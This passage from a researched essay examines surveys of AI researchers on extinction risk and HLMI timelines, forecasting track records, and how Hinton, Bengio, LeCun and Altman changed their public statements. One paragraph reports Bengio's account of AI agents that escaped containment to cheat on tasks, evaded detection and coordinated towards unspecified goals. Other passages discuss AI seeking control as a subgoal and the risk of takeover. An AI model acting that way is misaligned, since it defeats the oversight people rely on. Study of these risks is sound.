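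Both of these gaps are larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, but they cast more doubt on the dates than on the shift. The team used the same wordings in both years, and the forecasts for tasks and for occupations both moved earlier. Even the 2023 wording that produced later forecasts gave a shorter wait for HLMI than the combined 2022 result of 37 years. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved by only one year on average, so the excitement of 2023 did not shorten every forecast by a decade.

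The risk answers also depend on wording. In 2023, each respondent got the outcome question and one of three others that did not assume HLMI. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second added a 100-year limit. The median answer to each was 5%. The third asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same catastrophe, and the median answer was 10%, the same as in 2022.

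The median should not be higher for the question about losing control (10%) than for the general question (5%), since losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. People often find a specific story easier to believe than the general category that contains it. But the gap between the medians also makes the difference in answers look bigger than it is. A small shift was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, as 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on the question about control, compared with 47% on the general one.

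### The objections and Grace's replies

In January 2024, news outlets ran headlines reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey from people in the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the scientific society AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would come about.

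Dietterich was right about the outcome question, but that assumption did not produce the 5%, because the other three questions did not include it and their medians were just as high or higher. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer, and the survey doesn't require them to defend their numbers. Grace more or less accepts this. She calls the answers rough estimates, but argues that governments have to act on somebody's guess anyway and that the results refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

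Van Erven's complaint is close to a weakness that Grace herself lists in the AI Impacts FAQ, which is that nobody knows what respondents were picturing. "Severe disempowerment" covers futures in which everybody is alive but machines are in charge, and some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction. The headlines about wiping out humanity were therefore stronger than the survey answers justified.

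O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the large survey at University College London (UCL), object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had "privileged access" to the future and that its questions exclude other ways of thinking about risk. They also complain that probabilities hide disagreement, but this applies more to the headlines than to the survey. In the published 2023 results, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

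In the 2023 survey, 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions of the question about extinction. Some critics had suspected that most people skipped these questions, since only about a quarter answered the version with the 100-year limit, but Grace explained that the team had assigned the versions at random to keep the survey short. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. These figures don't cover the 2022 survey, in which far more people dropped out partway through.

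Others suspected that people write "5%" just to mean "very unlikely". The main evidence is the experiment in which college graduates' estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that it would be strange to reinterpret the 5% answers while taking the many answers of 10% and above literally. She also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

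This answers the suspicion about rounding. It is a weaker answer to the lightning experiment, where people gave a different number because they had something to compare it with, not because they had mistyped a tiny one. Grace notes that researchers have seen this effect only once and that the smaller answers are not necessarily better. A future round of ESPAI could easily test for the effect by showing the lightning figure to some respondents.

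Non-response is the most serious problem, because 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not answer. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered each person $50. Grace's best evidence against bias comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so activists keen to be counted cannot have produced the result.

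Sceptics may instead have chosen not to take part. Dietterich did not, and neither did Margaret Mitchell, who told Scientific American that she doesn't usually respond to strangers who email her with extra work. In 2024 Grace asked people who had declined why they did so. Only twelve replied, and two of them had declined because of the effects they expected such research to have. One feared that it would help the case for slowing AI down, and the other that it would draw attention away from present problems.

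In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but 85% of the people invited did not respond. If 48% of those nonrespondents would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would fall just below half. The claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk could therefore be wrong because of a modest difference between the two groups. The claim that a large minority do is much safer, since the overall share would still be about 37% even if only a third of nonrespondents agreed.

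Critics also pointed to the survey's funders, including Open Philanthropy, which had supported work on existential risk. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias while introducing bias to please a donor. That is a good reply to the charge of rigging, but a team's interests can still influence which questions it thinks of asking. They surely did at UCL too, where O'Donovan and colleagues study responsible innovation.

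### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues sent their survey to 99,516 people in June 2024 and closed it a month later. They published the paper in March 2026, when the responses were about 20 months old. Respondents were generally positive about AI, with 87% saying that its benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% saying that the risks are greater.

O'Donovan and colleagues give the UCL survey's response rate as 7.6%, the share of invited people who started the survey. Grace gives 4%, the share whose answers were included in the analysis, and compares it with ESPAI's 15%. But the 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, so neither UCL figure is quite comparable.

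| | UCL, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 99,516 | 18,459, without bounced emails |
| Opened or started the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (18%) |
| Finished it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (14%) |
| Included in the results | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (15%) |

The fairest comparison counts only people who finished the survey, and by that measure ESPAI's response rate was two to three times UCL's. UCL did not pay participants, which probably explains some of the difference. The analysis leaves out a fifth of the completed UCL surveys. The paper says the team kept only those with a "yes" on the consent form, which is presumably why.

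The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Respondents named hype (5.1%) more often than alignment and control (4.0%) or existential risk (3.4%).

The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The team put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" in a separate category for safety (1.6%), and had others for advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk and alignment, these add up to 12%, though the combined share may be somewhat lower because one answer could fall into several categories. Grouped this way, worries about advanced AI would be about as common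 as worries about malicious use, but nearly nine in ten researchers would still be most worried about something else.

This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of something like extinction, because people often worry more about a harm they expect than about a much worse one they think unlikely. In 2023 the ESPAI team also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came top, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern.

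Other ESPAI answers suggest that most respondents did not treat a one in twenty chance of human extinction as an overriding concern. In 2023 a majority rated the problem of machines giving people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" as very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Only 5% wanted AI progress to be much slower, while 39% wanted it to be faster, and 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

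A researcher can therefore honestly put the risk at 5% in a survey and also tell a reporter that the public is too frightened. This helps explain why researchers were publicly silent about the danger in 2016. They were already giving the 5% estimate, but most of those who gave it did not see it as a reason to raise the alarm.

### Other groups, other answers

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey of 475 AAAI members, published in 2025. It asked about claims that researchers thought the public was getting wrong. Of the respondents, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This does not contradict ESPAI's date of 2047, because respondents could expect new methods to arrive by then. Like Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows nine years earlier, the question did not measure how dangerous respondents thought AGI would be. The survey also found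 that 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, but the word "acceptable" probably made that option easy to choose.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of 111 people, about 10% of those Field had emailed. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he took part in. Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, which is close to the AAAI result, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

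In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, but a journalist could support either side by reporting only one of the figures as what experts think.

Answers varied widely with people's jobs. Asked to rate the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Field found that 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the argument behind Russell's coffee robot, or knew it only by name. People who knew less of the safety literature were also less worried. Among those familiar with methods for supervising systems more capable than their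 supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. The correlation could just as well run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. In his own experiment, respondents read a short text, in some cases by Russell or another writer who warns about AI, and their opinions hardly changed, which points towards the second explanation. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but one would expect it to have a noticeable effect if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism.

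O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern. About 5% of the researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. A survey that reaches a larger share of the first group will therefore report more worry about existential risk or alignment and less about hype.

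In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people who were coming. They published the answers of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related work. The median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the average was 34%. The median date for an even chance of AGI, which the organisers defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033.

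The table compares this with other groups. The three results from 2022 come from a forecasting study that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Respondents | Year | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
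| 15 specialists in existential risk | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 655 AI authors (ESPAI) | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| 59 safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Disempowerment is a broader outcome than extinction, and some of the safety leaders said that most of their probability was for disempowerment. The question they answered did not mention AI as the cause, and AI had improved a great deal since 2023. But these differences are unlikely to account for a gap this large. The summit was for people who work on existential risk, and few people choose that work if they think the risk is negligible. Müller and Bostrom's survey had the same selection problem in 2013, when people at AGI conferences gave existential catastrophe three times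 the probability that the most cited AI authors did.

Selection doesn't make the safety leaders wrong, and they have probably thought about the question for longer than most conference authors. But they differ from cardiologists, who specialize in a disease that everyone agrees exists, because researchers still dispute whether there is a serious danger here. The lowest answer any of the 59 gave was 5%, the same as the typical answer in ESPAI.

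## Whether surprising capabilities changed researchers' minds

The simplest explanation for the new public message is that AI improved much faster than researchers had expected. If so, those who changed their message should once have thought human-level AI was far away, then moved their forecasts earlier soon after an impressive result. They should also be able to name that result. The surveys partly fit this explanation, since the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. But surveys don't record why people changed their answers, so the best evidence of their reasons is what individual researchers have said, checked against their earlier statements.

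### Hinton's account

In May 2023 Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, as Fortune (2023) reported. He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away and now considered five to 20 years more likely. One cause was PaLM, a large language model from Google. Hinton had told people for years that it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke was funny. He made up a joke, gave it to PaLM and got a clear explanation.

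This account fits the hypothesis, though the timing is a little loose. Google published examples of PaLM explaining jokes in April 2022, and Hinton hinted at alarm in March 2023. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* recounts that when CBS News asked him that month how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable". In that interview he gave his old estimate as 20 to 50 years, so his descriptions of his earlier expectations varied slightly even within a few weeks.

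Hinton's other reason, an argument about hardware, was that neural networks are much better than people at sharing what they have learned. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* calls this realisation another "Damascene moment". He explained the idea in a Cambridge lecture on 25 May 2023, and CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) reprints his summary.

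A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are the strengths of its connections. On digital computers, the same weights produce the same behaviour on every machine. Developers can therefore run thousands of copies of a model on different data, average the changes to their weights, and apply the average to every copy, so that each benefits from data it has never seen. People can't do this because every brain is wired differently, and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. Instead, a teacher has to put knowledge into sentences and the pupil has to learn to give similar answers, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits of information, while copies of a large model can exchange a trillion numbers.

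Hinton had recently been looking for ways to make computers learn more as brains do, on analog hardware that uses very little power. What such a machine learned would depend on the quirks of its particular hardware and would be lost when that hardware failed. He had assumed that AI would need to become more like the brain to become much more capable. By 2023 he suspected that digital learning was already better, partly because nobody had found a learning method for analog hardware that scales nearly as well as backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how to adjust each weight in a digital network.

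Hinton also noted that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the technology behind ChatGPT has at most a trillion. Yet he estimated that GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, and suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" (quoted in WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*).

GPT-4's knowledge doesn't show that it learns more from each page than a person does, because it learned from far more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Ng had used a similar comparison in 2015 to argue that machines learn much less efficiently than people. Hinton's point about sharing is stronger, because it explains how a model can take in so much text. But engineers had been training networks on many machines at once for about a decade, so he could have made it much earlier. He seems to have taken it seriously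 only when models became good enough for it to matter.

Hinton relied on instrumental convergence, the argument behind Russell's coffee robot, to argue that intelligent machines would hurt people. Neither PaLM's explanation of a joke nor the comparison with brains implies this. He said in May 2023 that sooner or later somebody would let AI systems create their own subgoals, and that getting more control would be one of them (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). He was still making this argument in September 2026 (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Others had published the argument before 2015, so its discovery can't explain why he changed his message in 2023.

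Hinton had accepted much of it by 2015. That November the New Yorker printed an exchange between him and Bostrom at a Royal Society event. Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", thought political systems would use it to terrorise people, and said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

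In November 2026, Hinton told an audience in Toronto that he and his peers had assumed throughout their careers that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*). This is hard to reconcile with what he told Bostrom. He may have been describing his general attitude while building the technology, but the older record suggests that his opinion of the danger changed less than he remembers. His predicted date did change a lot, from 2070 at the earliest to possibly as soon as 2028.

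Hinton's estimates of the danger have varied since then. He has often put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. In autumn 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). A week later, the headline of an interview by Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. One headline is not enough to conclude that he has revised his estimate, but all of these figures are better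 read as rough judgments than as the results of a calculation.

### Bengio's account

On 5 April 2023, within two weeks of the pause letter's publication, Bengio wrote that there had been an "unexpected acceleration", that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that his opinion had changed (quoted in Matuschak (2023), *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*). By April 2022, GPT-3 had been in use for almost two years, so it had evidently not been enough to persuade him. He was reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which he thought could pass for people in conversation. In July 2023 he told senators that leading researchers, including himself, had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take between a few years and a couple of decades.

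Bengio's earlier statements support this account. In the 2019 Facebook debate, he could not rule out uncontrollable AI but did not think it was imminent. In an August 2023 essay, he admitted he had known the arguments for years without taking them seriously enough, and suspected he had wanted to feel good about his work. The surprise seems to have convinced him that an argument he already half accepted was urgent.

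Bengio's warnings in 2026 draw on AI systems acting against instructions, which is much more direct evidence of danger than the capabilities that surprised him in 2023. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. He told AFP that humanity was "losing control" and needed guardrails like those for nuclear arms (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). A week later he took the same concerns to the United Nations (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

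### Forecasts written down in advance

People can exaggerate or revise their accounts of past surprise, so forecasts made before the events are useful evidence. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four tests by 30 June 2022. The tests included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.

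Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a later set of forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would develop by the end of the year. They were mostly readers of the website AI Digest and its social media posts. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so they anticipated much faster progress than typical researchers did.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
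|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Recognising actions in short videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Classifying images altered to fool the program, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |
| Cybench (computer security problems), 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
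| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4 points too high |

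The forecast error on MATH was by far the largest. The forecasters had expected a score of 52% in 2025, and Google's model Minerva nearly reached it three years early. Google announced the result on the last day of the contest. Had the contest closed a day earlier, the measured error would have been much smaller, but the forecast would still have been wrong a day later. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and he thought the typical machine learning researcher expected even slower progress.

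The forecasts for 2025 were too low on some questions and too high on others. People who already expected rapid progress predicted most of the test scores fairly well, and Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The forecasters were worse at predicting some effects outside the tests. OpenAI raised its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models from "medium" to "high", which the median forecaster had thought only 30% likely. The forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry.

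In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts predicted technical progress and the risk of catastrophe. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date for the first AI gold medal was 2035, and the AI experts' was 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems.

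The Olympiad result alone would not show that the experts had forecast badly, since events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen. But participants also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and experts about 25%, so the results surprised the experts too, though less than the superforecasters.

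The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has questioned more than 300 experts since June 2025. Most of its forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, so its accuracy is still largely unknown. The experts' forecasts vary widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

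Experts also appear to have revised their expectations more than the public has. In Walsh's 2017 survey, general readers expected human-level AI to arrive more than twenty years earlier than researchers did. In the panel's first three rounds, the American public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. The comparison is rough because the two groups of non-experts are very different.

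On the whole, these records support the claim that AI surprised well-informed people, especially between 2021 and 2023. They give weaker support to the idea that surprising results make researchers speak out. Minerva's score in June 2022 was the largest measured surprise, but the ESPAI round that began that month found almost no change in the forecast date for HLMI. The systems Hinton and Bengio named were ones they could talk to, and a conversation with a chatbot may be more persuasive than a test score, even for a specialist.

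### Expecting AI sooner and expecting it to be dangerous

A surprising result is much stronger evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about what it will do. The chance of an AI catastrophe within twenty years is roughly the chance that somebody builds dangerously capable AI in that time, multiplied by the chance that it then goes catastrophically wrong. A researcher who puts these at 20% and 5% gets a 1% chance of catastrophe. If seeing ChatGPT leads the researcher to raise the first figure to 60%, the chance of catastrophe triples to 3%, even though the researcher thinks powerful AI is no more dangerous than before.

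This is close to what happened in the surveys, where the forecast dates moved but the median answer on extinction risk stayed at 5%. It also fits Hinton's and Bengio's older remarks. A shorter wait can also raise the risk estimate, because it leaves less time for safety research, and Hinton now says that people have only "a couple of years to adapt". But someone who expects the safety problem to be easy has little reason to revise their risk estimate because the date has moved.

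Researchers could also be worried about AI without having been surprised by its progress. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, had been worried about AI takeover long before ChatGPT. Yet in early 2022 he put the chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 at only 8%, almost the same as the tournament's experts. In November 2026 he told the Toronto audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, as Field reported. Legg, who was already concerned in 2015, had expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, so the progress of 2023 is unlikely to have shocked him. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship to how likely they thought extinction was.

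### Why LeCun did not change his mind

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, knew the technology as well as they did, and saw the same results, but he did not become alarmed. This suggests that surprise at AI's new abilities was not enough to cause alarm.

He took the progress into account. In 2015 he treated the singularity as a subject for science fiction. By October 2024 he was saying that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and that this did not differ much from Altman's forecast. He added that it could easily take much longer. His estimate had moved close to the one Hinton gave in 2023, but he still dismissed the danger.

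He could do this because he thought language models would not lead to human-level AI, however useful they became. In a 2022 interview he gave the example of putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he thought no text described this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Chatbots soon answered questions about this correctly. His specific prediction had clearly failed, and that should have made him less confident about what models cannot learn from text.

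He also had a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreparably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Newer models check their work and go back when a line of reasoning fails. The best score on FrontierMath, where a solution can take many steps, rose from 2% to about 41% in roughly a year.

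LeCun's argument about data is stronger. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes over some 16,000 waking hours, about fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, but LeCun answers that repetition lets a learner discover how objects behave. This would explain why AI can win Olympiad medals while robots still struggle with housework. Other researchers also doubt that current methods are enough, and 76% of the AAAI members surveyed in 2025 thought that scaling them up was unlikely to produce AGI.

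None of this would make human-level AI safe once it arrived. LeCun thinks it will be safe partly because he expects it to have a different design, with built-in limits. He also relies on his older beliefs that intelligence brings no wish to dominate and that engineers will correct their mistakes. Someone who accepts these premises can admire each new language model without becoming more afraid, and can treat its misbehaviour as a fault of a technology that will be replaced.

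LeCun's argument depends mostly on his premise about design, which surprising results from language models test least. Nobody has yet built a system of the kind he proposes with near human-level ability, so the claim that it would be safe is also a forecast. Such a system would also offer little protection if companies reached dangerous capabilities with language models first. LeCun thinks language models can't reach them, but he also thought they couldn't learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, and later models answered that question correctly.

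## How employers, funding and regulation affected what researchers said

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio had all seen what language models could do but told the public different things, perhaps partly because of their employers. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away and stood to lose from rules about who may publish them. Hinton gave his full warning only in the week he left Google. People on both sides of the argument accuse their opponents of such motives, saying either that companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors or that they hide it to keep regulators away.

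| Incentive | What it predicts people will say | When the effect should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Protect research funding from a backlash against hype | Reassurance | When money is scarce or promises have just failed |
| Avoid regulation | Reassurance | When legislators are considering a specific bill |
| Impress investors | Warnings that imply great power | Before a company raises money or sells shares |
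| Shape the rules to burden competitors | Warnings, with support for rules that large companies can easily meet | While legislators are deciding what to regulate |
| Win grants for safety research | Warnings | When donors who worry about AI have a lot to give |
| Avoid lawsuits or helping a competitor | Vague statements or silence | When lawyers or publicists review what employees say |

### Predicting first and explaining afterwards

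A critic who has six incentives to choose from can explain almost any statement. The critic can say that Amodei is advertising how powerful his models are when he puts the chance of disaster at 25%, and that he is calming investors when he tells a television interviewer, two months before Anthropic sells shares, that the chance is "not all that high". An explanation that would have fitted the opposite statement just as well doesn't help establish why he made this one.

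A fairer way to test whether interests explain a researcher's views is to predict how those views will change when the interests do. If Meta's interests explained LeCun's calm about AI, he should have sounded more worried after he left the company at the end of 2025, and he did not. His new company competes with the makers of language models and may gain when people think little of those models, but that cannot explain views he held before it existed. LeCun was already complaining about AI hype in 2013, the year Facebook hired him, so he probably chose employers who suited his views at least as much as they influenced him.

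Hinton fits the incentive explanation better, because he spoke more freely after leaving Google and said he had left in order to do so. But he was still at Google in March 2023 when he told CBS that extinction was "not inconceivable", so his job seems to have made him more guarded without stopping him from discussing the danger publicly.

In two documented cases, employers wanted the public message about AI to be reassuring. In his book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a meeting in 2014 at which Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg was worried that lawmakers would come to see companies like Facebook as dangerous, and he brought several of his researchers, including LeCun, for support. In 2020 Google managers told researchers to strike a positive tone about the company's products. No comparable instruction to sound more frightened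 has come to light, though a company might not put one in writing.

California's SB 1047 was a clearer test of the two theories about regulation, because they predicted different responses from the companies. If companies were warning of catastrophe to get rules that only they could afford, they should have welcomed a bill that applied only to very expensive models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after its sponsor, Scott Wiener, amended it. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, so it may have wanted a law that suited it better, but that is hard to distinguish from not wanting one. More than a hundred current and former employees of these companies backed the bill, which shows that employers did not fully control what their researchers said.

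### Industry's share of the field

Companies have become far more important to AI research since 2015. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in Science in 2023 that industry hired about 70% of new PhDs in AI in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one author from a company rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% of them in 2021. US government agencies outside the military allocated $1.5 billion for AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

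Large technology companies also fund university researchers. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received some from these companies. Researchers who warn about AI's dangers have donors too. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that considers AI a grave risk. In 2025 Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million from donors, several of whom fund work on AI risk.

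If working for a company changed what researchers believe, researchers in industry and at universities should answer anonymous surveys differently. In Field's survey, researchers in industry agreed only slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated. This difference fits the suspicion that people prefer not to think badly of their source of income, and is the opposite of what one would expect if many company researchers had convinced themselves that AI would be catastrophic. The survey was small, though, so the difference could be due to chance. ESPAI and the University College London survey each had thousands of respondents and would allow a much better comparison.

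Field's safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than either group, so what people worked on mattered far more than whether a company paid them. Incentives could explain this too, since a safety researcher's job depends on there being a danger, but it is at least as likely that people took those jobs because they were already worried.

### Sam Altman's changing statements

Altman's statements are evidence about company messaging rather than what researchers believe, but they are useful because they go back to before OpenAI existed. The campaign group ControlAI has collected many of them with dates.

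| Date | On the danger | On regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Governments should regulate it |
| January to May 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us"; signs the extinction statement | A new agency should license powerful models |
| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | |
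| May 2025 | | Vetting before release would be "disastrous" |
| October 2025 | "Yes", when asked if superintelligence is still the greatest threat | |
| September 2026 | | Welcomes a federal framework of safety requirements |

Altman published the first of these remarks in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, when he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI did not launch until December 2015, so he wasn't advertising its products. But his fear of AI soon became part of the case for founding the company. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build such AI anyway, it would be good if it weren't Google.

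Sam Altman changed his position on regulation far more than his position on danger. In 2023 he told senators that a licensing agency should be able to "take that license away" from companies that broke safety standards. Two years later, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". When asked whether the government's standards institute should set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it" (Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*). Peter Wildeford compares the two hearings in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asks what had changed. The post includes a guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

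That guess is plausible, because the mood in Washington had changed from restraining AI to building it faster. In 2023, while Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high risk. A person can sincerely want a regulator for future superintelligence without wanting extra paperwork for GPT-3. But OpenAI seems to have opposed every specific rule that came close to affecting its current products.

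Altman seems to have held roughly the same belief about the danger throughout and decided how much of it to tell each audience. None of this shows that he made the danger up. If he had raised it only to sell AI or to win regulation, he would have had no obvious reason to answer "Yes" in October 2025, five months after telling the Senate to leave the industry alone.

### Warnings as marketing

The most common accusation against people who warn about AI is that they are selling something. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really calling what they do "maximally important" and asking for investment on an unprecedented scale. The media scholar Serazio, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), accepts that the risks can be real and the people sincere, but thinks the warnings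 advertise the technology anyway, "intentional or not". Customers may conclude that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can also handle routine office work.

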